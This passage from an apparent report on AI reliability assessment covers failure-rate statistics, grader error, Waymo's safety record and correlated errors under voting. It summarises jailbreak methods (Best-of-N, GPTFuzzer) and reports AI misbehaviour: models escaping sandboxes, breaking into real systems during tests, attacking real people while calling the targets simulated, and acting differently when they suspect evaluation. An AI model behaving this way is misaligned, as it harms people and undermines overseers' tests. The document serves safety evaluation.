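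The misuse rate in ordinary work also depends on how often such opportunities arise. If they arise in one task in 10,000, Mythos 5.2 would misuse them in about three tasks per million. Developers would have to measure that frequency separately, and it can change whenever someone reconfigures a sandbox.

A *completion* is one response by the model, and an agent may need hundreds of them for a single task. If failures are independent, a failure rate of 0.01% per completion gives an almost 1% chance of at least one failure in a task with 100 completions.

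An agent's failures are often concentrated on the harder tasks. *τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024) tested agents on simulated customer-service requests several times each and measured how often they succeeded on every attempt. GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt. If every task had the same 61% chance, the agent would succeed eight times in a row on only 2% of them. The measured figure was much higher, though still under 25%. The benchmark score is the average of pᵢ^k over all tasks, where pᵢ is the chance of success on task i and k is the number of attempts. Easy tasks raise this average, while the agent fails repeatedly on hard ones. A customer with a hard request therefore can't count on a second attempt to fix the problem.

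The choice of denominator can change a failure rate by a factor of thousands. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two searches for cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The first covered about 141,000 transcripts in which the company thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or about 2 per 100,000. The second covered about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four, or about 8 per billion. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower mainly because the wider search included many transcripts that offered little or no opportunity for a break-in.

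All four incidents also occurred in exercises built by one outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Neither rate is therefore a good guide to how often a differently built exercise would go wrong.

### A billion requests a day

A chatbot that answers a billion requests a day with a failure probability of 10^-6 per request would fail about 1,000 times a day. The table compares this with what one person who sends 20 requests a day would experience. The last column gives the cost of enough failure-free trials for 95% confidence, assuming each trial costs one cent to run and grade.

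| Failure probability per request | Failures per day across all users | One person's average wait for a failure | Cost of the trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 1 million | 50 days | $30 |
| 10^-4 | 100,000 | 1.4 years | $300 |
| 10^-6 | 1,000 | 137 years | $30,000 |
| 10^-9 | 1 | 137,000 years | $30 million |

At a failure rate of 10^-6, most people will never see a failure, but the company will have a thousand every day. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a failure does. A thousand wrong cooking times a day are a nuisance, but a thousand payments to the wrong account would probably shut the service down. Shaw argues that the required confidence should rise with the consequences of failure and with the degree of automation, because people become less likely to notice a problem and step in. She warns that successful products tend to take on new responsibilities, so a failure rate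 that was good enough for a writing assistant may be far too high once the same model can send emails.

An average of 1,000 a day can also hide very bad days. Shaw describes how, on July 19, 2024, a flawed configuration file sent out by the security company CrowdStrike caused outages on 8.5 million Windows machines and more than $5 billion in damage. CrowdStrike's first explanation was, in essence, that it had validated the program months earlier and had changed only data. A model's weights are also data, and a company can replace them for all its users at once, so a new version with a serious fault could cause years' worth of failures in an afternoon.

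### What millions of trials could support

The low prices in the table make statistical testing more practical. Butler and Finelli assumed that a project could afford about ten copies of a flight computer, but a developer can run thousands of copies of a language model at once. Three million failure-free trials would support a failure probability of 10^-6, provided that the trials matched real use and were graded correctly. That is a tenth of the lowest failure probability in the SIL 4 band for functions that act only rarely.

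Agents cost more to test. Suppose an hour of agent work, including grading, costs $10. SIL 1, the weakest level for functions in continuous use, allows up to 10^-5 dangerous failures per hour, so demonstrating it would take 300,000 failure-free hours and cost $3 million. Demonstrating the highest failure rate allowed under SIL 2, 10^-6 per hour, would take 3 million hours and cost $30 million. A large AI company could pay for either test, and 10,000 copies of the agent running in parallel would finish the SIL 2 test in 300 hours. Demonstrating SIL 4 would cost at least $3 billion.

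For now, the models' behavior is a bigger obstacle than the budget. At a failure rate of 3.1%, Mythos 5.2 would be expected to fail 93 times in 3,000 weakened-sandbox scenarios. A test of that size would measure that rate well, but it wouldn't support a claim that the rate is only 1 in 1,000.

Broad safety audits are smaller than these hypothetical tests. According to *Section 4a*, Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos Preview had 2,300 sessions in about 1,150 scenarios. If a kind of failure never appeared and the sessions were independent, the upper limit on its rate in those scenarios would be about 1 in 770. If the two sessions in each scenario always had the same outcome, the audit would amount to 1,150 trials, and the limit would be 1 in 380.

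### Graders that make mistakes

Millions of trials are affordable only if a machine grades them, and for open-ended answers the grader is usually another language model. This is the test oracle, and it can make two kinds of mistake. Let p be the true failure rate, m the share of failures that the grader misses, and f the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. The share of answers it flags is then

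p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

When a model's failure rate p is 10^-6 and the grader's false-positive rate f is 0.1%, almost all the answers flagged in a test of three million trials are grader errors. If the developers know only that f is between 0.05% and 0.15%, they can't use the flagged share to tell a model that never fails from one that fails once in 1,000 answers.

People can remove most false alarms by checking the roughly 3,000 flagged answers, which would take about eight hours at ten seconds each. Missed failures are harder to find because they are among the 2,997,000 answers that passed. If people check 3,000 of those at random and find no failures, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the passed answers is a failure. To confirm a failure rate of 10^-6 this way, they would have to read nearly all three million.

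Planting known failures is more efficient. If the grader catches all of 300 planted failures, the 3/p rule gives 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of failures of the same kinds. A miss rate m this low barely changes the upper bound on the failure rate, which after n trials with no detected failures is 3/(n(1 − m)) instead of 3/n. A grader that misses half of all failures at random only doubles the number of trials needed. But the grader may still miss every failure of a kind that nobody planted, such as a factual error that the grading model would also make.

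Anthropic's search for break-ins had these problems on a large scale. The first search relied on an AI agent to find relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set that also had internet access, including those with the fourth incident. The wider search used a filter that took little compute to flag signs such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, about 2% of the total. It found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is encouraging, but it gives 95% confidence only that the search catches at least 47% of such incidents, because a search that catches 47% has a 5% chance of finding all four. The search's designers also already knew about those four incidents.

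### Users and attackers change the inputs

A failure rate is valid only for the operational profile that produced it. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, build the profile into their estimate for image classifiers. They divide the possible images into small cells and calculate

probability of misclassification = Σ (chance that an input falls in the cell) × (share of the cell that the network gets wrong).

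The engineers choose cells so small that all the images in one should have the same label. This also gives them a test oracle, because they can use the label of one image as the right answer for the others in its cell.

The same sum works for larger groups. Suppose a classifier makes an error on 1 in 100,000 clear images and 1 in 50 foggy ones, and 1% of images are foggy. Its overall error rate is about 2.1 × 10^-4, and 95% of the errors come from foggy images. In a town where 10% of images are foggy, the same classifier's error rate is almost ten times as high. Engineers can look up how often a town has fog, but nobody has a similar table for what people will ask a chatbot next year. Two prompts that differ by one word may also need opposite answers, so small cells wouldn't solve the oracle problem for text.

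Even the wording around a task can greatly change the failure rate. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures reduced how often Claude models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%, including describing the sandbox and its rules to the model and giving it a way to report weaknesses. A customer who leaves out the description may therefore have a much higher failure rate than the developer measured.

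Attackers deliberately change the operational profile, the mix of inputs a model receives. If one variation of a forbidden request in 10,000 gets through, an ordinary user will rarely see a failure, but someone who tries 10,000 independent variations has a 63% chance of success. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) altered requests at random, for instance by scrambling letters and changing capitals. With up to 10,000 attempts per request, they got harmful answers from GPT-4o on 89% of requests and from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 78%.

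The effort needed to cause a failure is therefore a better measure than a failure rate when users are hostile. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement, reports how long AISI's experts needed to find a *universal jailbreak*, a general method for getting around a model's safety rules. The time rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The experts could still bypass the protections of every system they tested. A few hours of expert work is a weak barrier, especially since the first person to succeed can publish the method.

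### Models that recognize tests

An ordinary program behaves better because it is being tested only if somebody wrote it to do so, but a language model can detect signs of a test in its prompt. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

In the worst case, the model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test and never suspects one in real use. Then only the 4% of trials in which it doesn't suspect a test are informative. If 3,000 trials produce no failures, only 120 are informative, and they support a failure rate below 1 in 40 instead of below 1 in 1,000. A larger test would not help if the model recognized every trial as a test.

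The worst case is probably too pessimistic, because a model may consider that it is in a test and then do what it would have done anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a more relevant measurement. During its audits, Anthropic used interpretability tools to examine the model's internals, and a judge scored how strongly any awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. The connection was strong enough to count in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimated how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because correcting a failure rate requires both estimates.

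A model that believes it is being tested may behave better or worse as a result. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the AISI exercise, in which the model had tried to attack real people through the software they relied on. In simulated repeats, Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Believing it was in a test seems to have made its behavior worse, or at least given it an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

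The size of the error depends on how much the model's rate of suspecting a test differs between testing and real use. If a model suspected a test 96% of the time in both, its measured failure rate would be fair. Developers can reduce the difference by building tests from real tasks. They can also compare the model's behavior on the same task with and without obvious signs of a test.

### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

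*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate failure rates far too low to observe directly. A language model calculates a probability for every token it might write next. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a particular dangerous answer gives the chance p that a prompt will produce it. Researchers can therefore identify a one-in-a-billion chance of that answer without running the prompt a billion times.

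They give each prompt the score −log(−log p), which rises with p. Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a nearly straight line as the score increases. They fit the line to the highest scores in a small test and extend it. For the riskiest of n prompts, a straight line means that

−log p = A × n^(−c),

where A and c are constants that come from the fit. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has p = 10^-9, and the riskiest of 1,000 has p = 10^-6. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 9 to 6, and it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten.

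| Number of prompts | Chance that the riskiest one produces the dangerous answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 1 million | about 1 in 60 |

A developer who ran each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on behaviors that included help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power, for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had used to fit the curve. They report that 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured risk. That is accurate enough to warn a developer before a release, but a factor of ten is the width of an SIL band. Any such curve holds only while new prompts resemble the old ones, and attackers will deliberately use prompts that don't.

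Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compared several methods for estimating how often small transformers, with one to four layers, pick a certain rare token on random prompts from a precisely defined distribution. The researchers ran more than four billion prompts to establish the true probabilities, which were between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs, so plain sampling would usually find no cases.

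The most accurate methods used *importance sampling*, which tests dangerous inputs more often than they really occur and then corrects for the difference. For example, suppose someone testing the C function that fails only on 65,535 picks that number half the time and one of the other numbers otherwise. Half the tests fail, but the bad input is picked 32,768 times as often as it really occurs, so each failure counts as only 1/32,768. The average over all the tests is 1/65,536, the true failure rate, and 1,000 tests are enough to get within a few percent of it. Plain sampling would need tens of millions of tests for the same precision.

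The tester has to know which inputs to focus on, though. If the function also failed on input 40,000, those 1,000 tests would probably miss it, and the estimate would be half the true value with no sign of the error. Wu and Hilton's programs searched for dangerous inputs automatically. Their other methods, which fitted a probability distribution to numbers inside the model and extended it into the rare range, did worse than importance sampling but better than plain sampling. Neither approach has an obvious way to handle a real chatbot's operational profile, which nobody can write down as a formula.

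### Fuzzing and coverage for neural networks

Dong and colleagues distinguish *assessment testing*, which estimates how reliable a system is, from *debug testing*, which tries to find as many faults as possible. Fuzzing and automated red-teaming are both debug testing. *GPTFuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) adapts a software fuzzer almost directly. It starts with human-written jailbreaks, has a language model vary them, tries each variation on the target, and keeps those that work as starting points for the next round. A conventional fuzzer does the same with files, except that it usually keeps those that reach new parts of the code.

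A fuzzer for ordinary software has a nearly perfect oracle because crashes are easy to detect. But a red-teaming program needs a judge to decide whether an answer is harmful, which introduces grading errors. Repair is also less certain, because a developer who retrains a model has no single faulty line to correct.

A red-teaming program keeps moving toward inputs that make the model fail, so its success rate doesn't measure how often the model fails for ordinary users. The success rate can easily be 50% for a model that fails one user in a million. A low success rate may mean that the model is robust or that the search was poor.

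Software testers also measure *code coverage*, the share of a program's code that their tests run. Low coverage is a useful warning that much of the code is untested, but high coverage proves less, because tests can run a faulty line without detecting the fault. Automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without detecting it. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, generated 31,000 sets of tests for five large Java programs. Among sets of the same size, coverage had a low to moderate correlation with the ability to detect faults.

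Code coverage doesn't show how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, because almost any input runs all of its code. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposed *neuron coverage*, the share of the network's units whose output rises above a chosen threshold in at least one test. In its experiments, ten random inputs reached 100% code coverage but activated at most 34% of the units, so more tests could still raise neuron coverage.

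Later studies found that raising coverage didn't help much. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) found no strong correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of errors it exposed on natural inputs. For *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues generated images to raise coverage. These images exposed fewer defects, looked less natural and pushed the network toward a narrower range of answers.

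The likely reason is that a programmer writes a branch of code to handle a particular case, such as a leap year, so running the branch tests something about that case. A unit in a neural network usually contributes to many unrelated answers, so activating it once tests very little about the others. A network can misclassify a pedestrian using only units that earlier tests activated.

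## The operating record of self-driving cars

Most failure rates for language models come from tests. Self-driving cars also rely on machine learning for their core functions, and they have the longest public safety record of any learned system in everyday use. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has offered driverless rides to the public in Phoenix since 2020.

### The 275-million-mile calculation

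In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove their safety. Human drivers in the US had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/p rule, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Proving stronger claims would take much longer, though claims about more common harms could be tested in much less time.

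| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for humans, after a test with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than for humans, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

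At the time, Google's 55 cars had driven 1.3 million miles in about six years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that the cars were safe enough to release.

The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same independent risk, that the cars never change, and that the human death rate is known exactly. Kalra and Paddock acknowledge that the human rate changes, and that it was 1.73 in 1994. They called the proof "impractical" on the further assumptions that the fleet would have 100 cars and that the proof had to come before release. Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week, nearly ten times as far as that fleet would. It can afford to because passengers pay for the rides, so the cars went into service before anyone had the evidence about deaths.

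### Starting from a prior belief

Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied conservative Bayesian inference in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). This method assumes the worst case consistent with the few beliefs an assessor can defend. An assessor who is already 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as they are. If she starts only 10% confident that it is 100 times safer, she needs 476 million miles, far more than RAND's figure.

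The 90% confidence has to come from evidence gathered before road testing. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulations and simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers can build these subsystems without machine learning and verify them by conventional methods. But 100 times safer means one death in about 9 billion miles, and it is hard to see what record of similar systems could justify 90% confidence in that rate. A stopping system also helps only if something detects the need to stop.

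The advantage disappears once there are deaths. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with 43 deaths, in which RAND's approach required about 5 billion miles and the paper's own approach required 79 billion, even with the 90% belief.

Both papers warn against judging safety by the number of *disengagements*, the times a human test driver takes over. That number may fall because the car has improved, or because the driver trusts it too much to step in. A developer who judged an AI agent by how rarely its users interrupt it would face the same problem.

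### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo published. The intervals do not include uncertainty in the human rate.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
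|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The figures through December 2025 were similar, with reductions of 82%, 83% and 92% according to Waymo.

Waymo's crash data come from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires, and Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. The human benchmark uses police reports and mileage from the same counties, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo raises the human injury figure because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

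In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It removed duplicate reports and kept only the crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS relied on Waymo for the mileage, and it could not calculate crash rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage.

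*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) collects objections from independent researchers. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan points out that Waymo has driven mostly on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. The benchmark only partly accounts for this, because it excludes freeways but not faster city roads. Phil Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon, notes that about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven empty, so there are fewer people in the car to injure. That can't explain much of the difference, since airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large. Missy Cummings of George Mason University asks how much remote human helpers contribute. This matters if the claim is about the software alone, because the crash rates measure the software and the helpers together.

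How safe self-driving cars appear also depends on which human drivers and cars they are compared with. Koopman notes in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that new cars are much safer than the average car on the road, which is about 12 years old. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than recent models driven by people. Nobody has a similar comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

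The mileage therefore supports the claim that Waymo's service has far fewer injury crashes per mile than the average driver on city streets in the places it serves. It doesn't support the same claim for freeways, snow or other companies' cars.

On the scale for safety functions, the record is respectable but far from aviation's. At 25 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles take about 11 million hours, roughly the lifetime flying hours of the aircraft fleet in Rushby's calculation. Three serious crashes in that time are about 2.8 × 10^-7 per hour, which would fall in the SIL 2 band. The comparison is loose, because the count includes crashes that other drivers caused and leaves out dangerous mistakes that hurt no one. Even with no serious crashes, the 3/p rule would support an upper bound of only 2.8 × 10^-7 per hour.

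### Too few miles for deaths

Waymo's mileage is now close to RAND's 275 million, but that figure applies only to a record without deaths. Zipper reports that Waymo cars had been involved in two fatal crashes by 127 million miles, though Waymo was not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, divides the crashes by the miles and gets a worse rate than the US average of about one death per 80 million miles.

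Two fatal crashes are too few for this comparison, because they are compatible with a true rate anywhere from one per 18 million miles to one per 520 million. The two rates are also measured differently. When two human-driven cars collide and one person dies, the national rate includes one death and the miles of both cars, whereas a fleet's rate includes every fatal crash involving its cars but only its own miles.

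With only two fatal crashes, Waymo would need to drive about 580 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below RAND's figure for human drivers. A third crash would raise this to about 710 million. It isn't always clear which crashes should count. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports a crash in Dallas in which another car struck a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Koopman thinks a clear comparison will take around 2 billion miles, and Waymo agrees that it has not yet driven enough.

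The rate of serious injuries is also in dispute. A report from Hunter College and the group Open Plans found that Waymo's rate of crashes with death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, objects that one crash in San Francisco makes up a third of the statistical case. In that crash, a Tesla traveling at 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars at a red light, and one of those cars bumped an empty Waymo. If the whole case rests on three crashes, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4.

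### Faults shared by the whole fleet

Human drivers make different mistakes at different times, but Waymo's cars run the same software and can fail together. When a power cut turned off traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many of the cars stopped at once and jammed major intersections.

Waymos in Atlanta and Austin had also driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. The company issued a software recall in December 2025 and said the fix had reached all its cars by November 17. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that in November 2026 the agency began examining whether the fix had worked, because most of the known incidents happened after November 17.

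Waymo's cars also made errors on freeways, where some drove past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. After more such incidents, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide and recalled its software for closed lanes before it had a remedy. A second recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the entire fleet.

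Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus and closed-lane faults, so neither affects its injury figures. A crash count used as a test oracle misses dangerous behavior that doesn't cause a crash. The freeway fault also shows that a record can be a poor guide to performance under a new operational profile, since a very good record on city streets gave no sign of the fault.

### What made the record possible

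Waymo's record depends on five conditions, which a general-purpose AI agent meets only in part.

| Condition | Waymo | General-purpose AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded operating area | The company chooses the cities and types of road | Customers can restrict its tools, but developers can't foresee its tasks |
| Countable harm | Collisions cause damage and leave sensor data | Wrong payments show up in accounts, but bad advice often goes unnoticed |
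| Human baseline | Police reports and mileage statistics | Few records of how often people make the same mistakes |
| Mandatory reports | Operators must report crashes, but not mileage | No comparable duty for everyday failures |
| Gradual expansion | Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023, Austin in 2024 | Possible, but a new model can reach millions of users in a day |

AI agents also lack a natural unit of exposure comparable to miles driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) could calculate a rate of 1.67 self-driving incidents per million miles because California publishes autonomous mileage, although the incidents and mileage didn't quite match because some of the incidents happened outside California. Miles are a reasonable measure because most miles of city driving are somewhat alike. Agent tasks can differ much more, from reading a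 calendar to transferring a company's savings.

A narrower agent could meet all five conditions. Suppose a company uses an agent only to pay invoices from approved suppliers. Its accountants can count wrong payments and compare the agent's error rate with that of the clerks who did the job before. The company can require a report of every error and start with invoices under $100. After a year, the agent would have a record much like Waymo's, though only for paying invoices.

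### What an update does to the evidence

Waymo's figures combine all the software versions it has used since it began operating without human drivers. The company argues that splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyze and that recent miles dominate the total. More than a third of the miles come from the first half of 2026. Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after major updates, because a bad update could suddenly make a safe car dangerous.

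Zhao, Salako and colleagues calculate a position between these two. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence under the 90% prior belief. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. If she is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million. If she is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed, because she no longer has a direct reason to believe that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver.

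An update matters less in practice when new evidence arrives quickly. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo should have about three injury crashes a week, and a version only as safe as human drivers would have about 15, so the company would probably notice the difference within a week or two. Three and a half weeks without a serious-injury crash would show with 95% confidence that the new version is better than human drivers at avoiding such crashes. Showing the same for deaths would take 69 weeks without a death. If Waymo makes major updates more often than every 69 weeks, no single version will drive enough miles to show this for deaths.

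A chatbot with a billion requests a day generates new evidence far faster than self-driving cars do. If somebody could grade the answers, a new version would have its three million trials in under five minutes.

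## Redundancy and guards around an unreliable component

Engineers often build reliable machines from unreliable parts. If each of two pumps fails to start once in 1,000 attempts, and the failures are independent, both will fail only once in a million attempts. Independence is often a fair assumption for pumps, which wear out at different times. But two copies of a program have the same faults and fail on the same inputs, so a second copy does not protect against those failures. *N-version programming* is meant to solve this problem. Separate teams write N programs from the same specification, all N run on every input, and a voter takes the majority answer. If this worked for learned systems, a company could combine several mediocre models into one very reliable one.

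### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reported the first experiment designed to test whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked 28th program.

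Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. At these failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs if their failures had been independent. This actually happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of them eight programs failed at once.

The students had made similar mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of these angles. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37 of the same inputs. The students probably didn't copy from each other, because the shared faults that the researchers first analyzed all involved programs from both universities.

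Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson had measured a casual classroom exercise, with small programs and too little testing, rather than rigorous N-version programming. In a later UCLA experiment with six programs, the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

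Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The later UCLA study had not tested for independence, and counting identical faults can't replace such a test, because quite different faults can cause failures on the same input. UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms, which gave the programmers less freedom to write different programs. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, had also found that failures were not independent, and one of the critics had worked on it.

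The reply is convincing about independence, but it doesn't show how strongly failures would coincide in large programs written by professional teams. Knight and Leveson never claimed that it did, or that voting is useless. In their experiment, the average three-program vote failed on about 4 inputs in 100,000, some 17 times fewer than the average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about 1 input in a million.

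### Hard inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already given a mathematical reason to expect such results. Let t(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. Averaged over the operational profile, a single version fails with probability E[t]. On a given input x, two separately written versions both fail with probability t(x)², so the overall chance that they fail together is E[t²]. Independence would make it (E[t])². The difference between the two is the variance of t:

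E[t²] − (E[t])² = Var(t).

The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally hard, which is rarely true.

Suppose that t is 0.1 on 1% of inputs and zero on the rest. A single version then fails with probability 0.1 × 0.01, or 10^-3. Two versions fail together with probability 0.1² × 0.01, or 10^-4, even if their teams never met. That is 100 times the 10^-6 expected if their failures were independent. If one version fails, the input must be among the hard 1%, where the other fails 10% of the time instead of the overall 0.1%.

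The table shows how often a majority vote fails in this example and in one with fewer but harder inputs. A single version has the same failure probability in every column.

| Versions | If failures were independent | t = 0.1 on 1 input in 100 | t = 0.6 on 1 input in 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-3 | 10^-3 | 1.0 × 10^-3 |
| 3 | 3 × 10^-6 | 2.8 × 10^-4 | 1.1 × 10^-3 |
| 5 | 10^-8 | 8.6 × 10^-5 | 1.1 × 10^-3 |
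| 7 | 3.5 × 10^-11 | 2.7 × 10^-5 | 1.2 × 10^-3 |

In the last column, voting makes the system worse. If most versions fail on an input, the majority is probably wrong, and adding versions makes a wrong result more likely. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, with difficulty levels they chose for illustration, a system needs 17 versions to get its failure probability below 10^-9, while the independence formula gives five.

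### Correlated errors in language models

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they are likely to share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

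The results of a legal benchmark, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), resemble the last column of the table. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The comparison is slightly unfair to voting, because the weaker models' votes counted as much as the best model's.

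Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for the cost of correlation. If the errors of N voters have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the group is worth about as much as

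N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent voters. Repeated answers from the same model often had correlations between 0.53 and 0.97, so 100 of them are worth between 1.03 and 1.9 independent answers.

Language models that grade other models' answers share errors too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.42 between the errors of leading judge models from different companies, about the same as between different Gemini models. By the formula, two such judges are worth 1.4 independent ones, and a hundred are worth 2.3. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight model was only 0.07, perhaps because different questions are hard for each. Such a pair is worth 1.9 independent judges, but mixed panels don't always have the most accurate majority vote.

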